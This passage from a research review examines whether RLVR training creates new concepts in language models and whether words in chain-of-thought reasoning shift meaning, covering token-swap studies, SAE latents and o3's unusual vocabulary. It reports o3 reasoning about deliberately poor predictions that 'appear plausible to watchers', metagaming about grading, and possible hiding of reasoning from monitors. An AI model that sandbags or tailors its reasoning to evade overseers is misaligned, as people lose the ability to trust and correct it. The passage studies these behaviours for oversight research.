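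The researchers then computed one direction from the trained models' activations on rewarded paths and another from penalized paths. The two were nearly opposite. Adding the penalty direction made a model describe itself negatively, doubt its answers, refuse requests and backtrack excessively on tasks unrelated to the maze. The reward direction had the opposite effects. The researchers call this an axis of functional welfare, meaning an estimate of how well the model is doing relative to its goals. They do not claim that the model experiences anything.

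The same directions had these effects in the models before any maze training. The axis distinguished good paths from bad ones only after training, which connected it to the maze. Showing that the model responded to the direction before maze training is much better evidence that the concept already existed than finding a latent that looks similar in both models.

These effects may not be specific to reinforcement learning, since they largely remained when the researchers replaced it with supervised training. The experiment therefore shows that training can attach an existing direction to new situations, but not that this requires rewards.

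### Few token choices change

Comparing models' outputs avoids the problems of dictionaries. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR. One was trained with GRPO in a setup called SimpleRL, and the other with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that restricts changes less. The team had both the base and the trained model predict each next token in answers that the trained model had written.

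The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much the trained model's predictions differ from the base model's. It is 0 for identical predictions and at most 0.69. If the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the trained model gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.10. The measured divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Training the model by imitation changed its predictions at many more positions.

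Even where the divergence was above 0.1, RLVR mostly promoted tokens that the base model already ranked highly. The trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three in over 90% of cases for SimpleRL and over 80% for DAPO. The token alone didn't determine whether a prediction changed, since "the" was among the most common tokens at changed positions, yet most predictions of "the" were unaffected.

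To find out whether these few positions matter, the team let one model write and used the other's choice only where their predictions differed enough. These are the results for AIME 2024:

| Model that writes | Source of the replaced tokens | Replaced tokens that differ, per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
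| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

Replacing a few dozen of the base model's tokens with SimpleRL's was enough to match SimpleRL's accuracy, and a similar number of replacements in the other direction removed the gain. The base model's tokens mostly looked reasonable, so the loss of accuracy didn't come from obvious mistakes. Accuracy also changed gradually with the number of tokens replaced, which suggests that many small choices contribute.

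In *Beyond Magnitude*, Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with three pairs of base and RLVR models, including Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO. They replaced a token if the trained model gave it a much lower probability than the base model did. They had to replace about 10% of tokens to reach the trained model's accuracy. Selecting positions by the size of the divergence between the two models required more replacements, and selecting those where the base model was most uncertain required even more. RLVR therefore doesn't only change predictions where the base model was uncertain.

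### From tokens to weights

Huang and colleagues explain the pattern by looking at the training signal. For one token in an answer, the total push on the model's scores for all possible tokens is:

push = 2 · |w| · (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave the token, and w depends mainly on how the answer scored against the others in its group. For the same w, a token with a probability of 1% gets 99 times as much push as one at 99%. In one DAPO step, about 59% of tokens had a probability of at least 98% and only 3% were below 2%, but unlikely tokens still accounted for most of the total push. When the researchers excluded the least likely tokens from the training answers, the model improved much less.

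This shows where in the text the training signal comes from, but not which weights it changes. The same weights process every token, so a strong signal from a few unlikely tokens could still change weights across the whole network. Ward and colleagues, cited by Venhoff and colleagues, recovered 73–90% of reasoning performance with rank-1 adapters, which can change a matrix's output along only one direction. A very small change to the weights can therefore recover most of the performance, but this doesn't show that the change RLVR makes is small.

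Transcoder adapters measure changes in computation, which bear more directly on concepts. With the base model's MLPs and no adapters, the most likely next token differed from the distilled model's 28.5% of the time. Adapters with one active latent per ten tokens cut this to 13.6%, and adapters with ten active latents per token cut it to 9.2%. A few active latents therefore capture most of the difference, at least in this distilled model. The same measurement on a model trained only by RLVR would be more informative here.

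Training could change many of a model's concepts even if it changes few of its output tokens. Many tokens, such as the second half of a word or the next digit of a copied number, are nearly determined by the preceding text, so two models can agree on them while representing the problem differently. Training could also rotate the direction that represents a concept and adjust the later layers to match, which would leave the output unchanged but make a dictionary learned before training inaccurate.

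The swap experiments show that the base model can make use of the trained model's better choices, but not that it has the concepts behind them. The trained model uses all its layers to choose each token it supplies. If a new concept made the trained model write "Alternatively" instead of "Therefore", the base model could continue from that word without having the concept.

### When does a concept count as new?

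Some of the disagreement is about what "new" means. On a strict definition, RLVR creates the concept "this approach is failing" only if nothing in the base model's activations already distinguishes failing approaches from promising ones. The activations probably do distinguish them, because pretraining text contains many abandoned and corrected solutions, but none of these studies tests this.

Under a less strict definition, a concept is old if the base model has a direction for it that already affects the model's behaviour. The functional welfare axis meets this definition. The categories from Venhoff and colleagues come fairly close, since directions for them work in base models that later went through RLVR. Under either definition, the 13 latents in the sample-difficulty study could be old concepts. They count as new only if any new pattern of activity counts as a new concept, and by that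 standard almost all training creates concepts.

In mathematics, the evidence best supports the view that RLVR mostly changes when a model uses concepts it already represents. Evidence on whether RLVR creates new concepts is much weaker, partly because the methods are better at finding old concepts than new ones. Researchers can easily show that a direction works in both the base model and the trained model, but to show that a concept is absent from the base model, they would have to rule out every form in which it might be stored.

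The effect on a model's concepts may also depend on how much training it receives. The runs in the sample-difficulty study lasted only 58 steps, and the hybrid left a large share of the gap unexplained in the bigger models. A model that spends much longer learning from its own answers has more chance to develop new concepts. Its answers could also change so much that it no longer uses words in their usual ways, which would make new concepts harder to recognise.

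### Training with latents

If latents show what a model is learning, developers might use them to improve RLVR, for example by choosing better training problems. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IRDS*, trained SAEs on the activations of three models before RLVR and grouped the latents into 256 clusters. Each cluster has a readable theme, such as circle geometry with coordinates. The method then picks problems that cover many themes, concentrating on those where the model often fails but can still learn.

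Li and colleagues estimate how much a model can learn from a problem by counting how many of eight attempts pass. They give a weight of 0.23 to a problem with four passes and 0.08 to one with none or eight, because a model trained with GRPO learns most from problems with mixed results.

Training on the selected problems gave higher accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks than the best competing selection method, by about 4 percentage points for two Qwen3 models and 0.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. The full method also uses information about gradients, so the latents may not account for all of the gain. But people can read the cluster themes to see what kinds of problems the method chose, which is harder with gradients alone.

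Latents can also be used during training, as in Reasoning Feature-Guided Optimization (RFGO), which the sample-difficulty study introduces. RFGO raises or lowers a token's weight by up to 20%, depending on how much the activity of reasoning latents in the token's sentence and later ones differs from the original model's. When all answers in a group get the same reward, RFGO replaces that reward with the average activity of those latents.

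RFGO averaged 38.4% on the five benchmarks, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training on all problems. Most of that difference comes from two extra problems solved on AIME 2024. Elsewhere in the study, ordinary training on all problems scored 37.6% and training on medium problems alone scored 38.1%, so the advantage could easily be noise. The comparison with training on hard problems is also unreliable, because the results listed for that run are identical to the untrained base model's.

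The replacement reward is the part most likely to change what the latents mean. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong, and the reasoning latents have an average activity of 0.50 in seven of them and 0.51 in the eighth. GRPO scales rewards by their spread within the group, so the eighth answer gets a score of about +2.6, as much as a single correct answer among seven wrong ones. Training then makes this wrong answer more likely because it activates those latents slightly more. If one of the latents responds to "Therefore", the model can increase its reward by writing "Therefore" more often.

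The researchers recognise that this could reward text that only looks like reasoning, so they keep the ordinary reward wherever it distinguishes between answers. But they don't report whether the latents still respond to the same things after RFGO training, or whether the latents' activity is still associated with correct answers. IRDS avoids this problem because it uses its latents only before training begins, so the model gets no reward for activating them.

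## Do words in written reasoning change meaning under reinforcement learning?

RLVR checks a model's final answer and ignores the wording of the chain of thought that led to it. A model could therefore start using familiar words in unfamiliar ways without losing any reward. Discussions of this possibility often run together three claims that need different evidence:

- Some words become more frequent. Counting them on the same prompts at several checkpoints is enough to show this.
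- Some words gain a new meaning, which is semantic drift. Someone has to work out what each use refers to, and rule out a mere change of subject.
- The new usage helps the model. A researcher has to remove or replace the words and see whether accuracy falls.

A word's main sense can seem to change just because the model writes about one subject more often. In an invented example, "scoreboard" appears 10 times per million tokens early in training, 8 times for a display in a game and twice for the system that grades the model. Later it appears 100 times, 20 for the display and 80 for the grading system. Over the same period, the model's references to grading, in any words, rise from 100 to 4,000 per million tokens, so "scoreboard" accounts for 2% of them at both points. The model refers to grading more often but is no more likely to use "scoreboard" when it does.

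### Unusual words in o3's reasoning

Much of the evidence comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. That year, Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published extracts from its chain of thought. In some, o3 repeats words such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "overshadows" ten or more times. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) cites their finding that "marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent in o3's reasoning on science questions as in ordinary human text. At that ratio, a word that appears once in ten million words of ordinary text would appear about once in 1,200 words of o3's reasoning.

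These counts show that o3 uses certain words more than human writers do. They don't include o3 before reinforcement learning, so they don't show when the overuse began. They also don't show what, if anything, "marinade" means to the model.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed some other words through training in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog. By metagaming they mean reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored when the grading or monitoring is not part of the task's story. They used five test scenarios to study checkpoints from the part of o3's reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. Early on, the model rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the story.

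1a3orn quotes a passage of o3's reasoning about whether to give deliberately poor predictions, which includes "we also want to appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests". "Watchers" here means whoever may be checking the model's work. This is close to the ordinary sense of people who are watching, and a reader who replied to 1a3orn thought that sense was enough to explain the word. "Aggregator" has moved further, from a program that collects material from many sources to some part of the grading system. Even that use could have begun as an ordinary description of a program that combines several scores.

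"Redwood" is a clearer case, because the name of one AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, became a loose term for the whole subject. In the five scenarios, the o3 checkpoints wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". The uses varied, but most had some connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. When METR, another evaluator, tested the later model GPT-5, it noticed that the model used "Redwood" for almost anything to do with safety or evaluation.

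The post is good evidence that what these words refer to changed during training, but weaker evidence that their meanings changed, because the model was also writing about different subjects. Over the same period, the share of responses in which the model said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, and a model that writes more about being graded will use more words for graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya didn't test whether the new terms improve the model's answers. They found the terms hard to notice and needed extensive manual reading to identify them, so a search for strange words would probably miss them.

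### Readability scores for 14 models

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) compared how readable the reasoning of 14 models was. GPT-4o scored each chain of thought, with higher scores for text that was harder to follow. DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and the Qwen model QwQ often lapsed into nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters, then gave a coherent final answer. R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30 and QwQ 3.78, while the Claude models' reasoning was easier to read. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to produce less readable reasoning, and harder questions also made the reasoning less readable.

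The result for R1 did not hold up. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran the same code on the same 100 graduate-level science questions, with three answers to each, but got R1 from a different hosting company. The average score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no response scored above 5. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40% to 29% overall and from 78% to 48% on the questions where the original reasoning had been most garbled. The first company had probably set the model up badly. Numerical precision doesn't seem to explain the gap, since both companies appear to have stored the model's numbers at the same reduced precision.

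Jose accepted this and replied that faulty setups had contaminated the results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its conclusions. Jose still found other parts interesting, including a test of whether the unreadable text was useful. In that test, cutting the reasoning off once it became hard to read reduced accuracy by 53%. But the cut also removed any sound reasoning that came later, so the unreadable text itself may have contributed little.

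Even an accurate readability score would not measure semantic drift. The sentence about watchers is easy to read, so GPT-4o would probably not give it a low score. A chain of thought that switches between English and Chinese may get a bad score even if every word keeps its usual meaning.

### What the reward permits

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that RLVR puts no limit on how strange a chain of thought can become. They define a model's language drift as its distance from how people write, averaged over prompts x:

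drift = average of KL(P_human(z, y | x) ‖ P_model(z, y | x))

Here z is the chain of thought, y is the answer, and the KL divergence is zero when the model and people write the same things with the same probabilities. The reward depends only on the total probability of the correct answer over all possible chains of thought, so two models with entirely different chains of thought can get the same reward. Training a model to imitate written solutions does limit how far its reasoning moves from ordinary human writing, because the solutions are at some fixed distance from that writing.

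Another theorem shows that, for any limit on drift, some model beyond the limit earns a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't keep reasoning readable without giving up performance. But their definition of drift includes the answers, so drift can grow even when no word has changed its meaning. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes the same reasoning as they do but answers correctly 99% of the time. Its drift is about 0.14. At 99.9% the drift is 0.37, and it grows without limit as the model approaches certainty. Sullivan and Koller reply that a model that gives right answers after people's wrong reasoning must be interpreting that reasoning differently. That seems fair for problems people can't solve, but not for cases where someone reasons soundly and then gives the wrong answer.

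The theorems therefore don't establish how much drift occurs in practice. To measure it, Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on school mathematics problems, with five runs of RLVR and five of imitation. They cut each chain of thought off at ten points and asked three other models to guess the eventual answer without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow, even between checkpoints of similar accuracy, but for Qwen there was almost no difference.

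They attribute the exception to how new the task was to each model. The base Qwen model scored only 20%, but in another 41% of cases it gave the right answer first and then kept writing. Most of its rise to 79% therefore came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could barely do the task before training and had to learn new behaviour, and drift may be a side effect. The study covered only three models and one dataset, so Qwen could differ for some other reason. The test can also mislead, because a model that leaves its decisive calculation until the end will look harder to follow even if it uses every word normally.

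For both Llama and Gemma, models from different RLVR runs were also worse at following each other's reasoning than models from different imitation runs. If drift in word meanings is the reason, the meanings changed differently in each run.

### Is o3 typical?

Some researchers expect drift by default whenever training rewards only outcomes. Jose, replying to 1a3orn, wrote that RLVR seems to produce strange text fairly consistently unless developers push against it. They can cite R1-Zero, which mixed languages in its reasoning, as well as o3. Models with readable reasoning don't refute this view, because their developers may have trained them to be readable. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on readable reasoning and rewarded it for keeping to one language, and Anthropic has trained some Claude models directly on their written reasoning.

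Others regard o3 as an exception. In nostalgebraist's experience, R1's reasoning on hard science questions is long but fluent throughout, while o3's starts odd and soon becomes unintelligible. Reasoning from many other model families, including Gemini, Grok, Kimi and GLM, also looks much closer to ordinary English. Some of these models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own later models share some of o3's vocabulary, but they may have learned it from o3's reasoning, in which case they aren't independent evidence.

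The two sides disagree partly about what would count as evidence. If unreadable reasoning is taken to show that drift happens by default, and readable reasoning only to show that the developer intervened, no finished model can count against the idea. Companies rarely publish enough about their training to show where they intervened. The two sides also have different degrees of change in mind, from a few familiar words with shifted senses to a whole new language. Even the smaller change is enough to mislead someone reading for signs of misbehaviour.

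The best available evidence for that weaker kind of drift comes from o3's checkpoints, which are all from one company. The stronger claim, that outcome rewards generally make reasoning unintelligible, has lost much of its support since the rerun of R1.

### Possible causes

Penalties on long reasoning, a common explanation for models' shorthand, may well encourage a clipped style, but they don't explain "scoreboard" or "aggregator", which are no shorter than "grader". DeepSeek-V3.2, which had such a penalty, does write more tersely as its reasoning goes on. It drops verbs and spaces, and on puzzles about animals it shortens "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". But these short forms take two tokens each, while the full words take one. One passage in this shorthand used 92 tokens and would have needed only 89 with the words written out. Compressed text should also carry more information per token,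 yet the token frequencies in a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B had about 0.7 bits less entropy than those of its ordinary chat version.

Leftover habits are a better explanation for words that seem to do nothing. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same score, so a stray "marinade" in a correct answer gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. Similarly, Meta's report on its Code World Model found that gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer at first, but could increase later, after some answers containing it had succeeded. If the words are leftover habits, removing them should do little harm.

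Other habits come from human text. Some models' reasoning contains Chinese typing errors in which the wrong character sounds the same as the right one. People make this mistake when they type by sound, so the models have probably copied it from hurried human notes.

Safety training explains at most part of o3's strange use of words. During safety training, OpenAI trained o3 on examples of written reasoning, and Schoen has since attributed most of the long loops of repeated words to this stage. Extracts that OpenAI published from before safety training support this, since they contain "vantage" and "illusions" but not in loops. The meaning of "watchers" had already shifted before safety training, so safety training can't have caused that change.

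1a3orn sets out several further possibilities, with a prediction for each:

| Proposed cause | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The new usage is a more efficient language | Removing the words hurts accuracy a great deal | No clean test on o3 |
| Nonsense clears the way for a fresh attempt | Strange words come in long blocks and help somewhat | One block in o3's reasoning ends with "Let's step back" |
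| The model is hiding its reasoning | More strange words where people are likely to check | "Marinade" was slightly rarer in alignment tests than on science questions |
| Wording drifts at random | Enforcing ordinary language costs nothing | DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language slightly reduced R1's performance |
| Learned routines conflict | Strange words on unusual questions, with no large increase over training | Not tested separately |

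Several of these could be true of the same model. A word might start as an accident, spread because it appeared in successful answers, and only later gain a use.

### Tokens that start without meaning

It is hard to separate a real word's new meaning from its old one. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, April 2026) avoids this problem by adding 64 new tokens to a model's vocabulary. These tokens start as random lists of numbers with no meaning. In the paper's method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, the model must write up to 128 of them instead of reasoning in words, and then answer in ordinary language.

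A warm-up stage makes the new tokens useful. The model is given a question, a written solution, a string of new tokens and the answer. While learning to produce the answer, it can use the question and the new tokens but not the written solution, so any information from the solution has to reach the answer through the tokens. The model then learns to generate the tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of this warm-up, reinforcement learning with GRPO rewards token sequences that lead to good answers. The reward is a score from 0 to 10 that another language model gives the answer, so this isn't strictly RLVR.

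These are the results for Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics:

| Version | Accuracy | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| New tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0% | 118 |
| New tokens, warm-up only | 88.0% | 173 |
| New tokens, warm-up and reinforcement learning | 90.8% | 144 |
| Ordinary words, imitation and reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 1,671 |

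The first strings in the warm-up used all 64 tokens equally often. By the end of the warm-up, a few tokens were more common than the rest. Reinforcement learning then made one of them, labelled F, far more common than any other. The token frequencies came to resemble word frequencies in a human language, with a few very common tokens and many rare ones.

Ramji and colleagues suggest that the model reuses certain tokens for concepts that come up often. The uneven frequencies don't establish this, because reinforcement learning without the warm-up also produced uneven frequencies, though a different token was the most common. That version was no better at mathematics than the original model. Training can therefore make a model use some tokens far more than others without making those tokens useful, which is a reason for caution about "marinade" as well.

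Shuffling the tokens provides better evidence that they carry information. It lowered the fully trained version's accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%, almost to the level of the original model. Before reinforcement learning, shuffling lowered accuracy by only 4.2 points, so this stage made the order of the tokens matter more.

Nobody knows what the individual tokens stand for, and Ramji and colleagues leave the question to future work. In the published examples, M, Q and R appear in both a counting problem and a probability problem, while the reasoning for a request for advice about a colleague who interrupts starts with F and T. So few examples are at most a hint that the tokens specialise. A token might instead work like a letter, with no meaning outside a sequence. The method forces the model to use the new tokens, so it shows that a model can reason in an invented vocabulary, but not that one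 would abandon ordinary words by itself.

### Consequences for labels and readouts

Most tools for extracting concepts rely on ordinary words at some point. The J-lens is the most vulnerable to changes in how words are used, because it names each direction with a single token. Suppose a base model represents grading in 100 places, and the top J-lens tokens include "grader" in 60 of them and "watchers" in 5. After training, they include "grader" in 20 and "watchers" in 60. An auditor who counts only "grader" will report that the concept has become much rarer, although the model represents it as often as before. With Abstract Chain-of-Thought, the readout might be "F", and the auditor couldn't identify the concept from that.

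Labels for SAE latents should be somewhat more reliable, because the labelling model reads whole passages. If a latent is active on "watchers", short excerpts might lead the model to label it "people observing", but longer excerpts about hidden tests should show that the word has another sense.

Natural Language Autoencoders could hide a change in a word's meaning. Both of their models start as copies of the model under study, so both might use "watchers" in its new sense. The reconstruction would then be accurate even though the description would mislead a person. Early training on another model's summaries should push both models towards ordinary usage, but no one seems to have checked whether this works for words whose meanings have changed.

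If separate training runs drift in different directions, a list of new word senses for one model may not help with the next. Words can also disappear from the written reasoning. In a scenario about falsifying logs, the share of o3's responses with metagaming fell from 54.9% late in its capabilities training to 2.7% in the released model. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight or had only stopped writing about it. Reading the activations could help distinguish these, but a researcher who searched them only for "grader" might miss a model that still represented "watchers".
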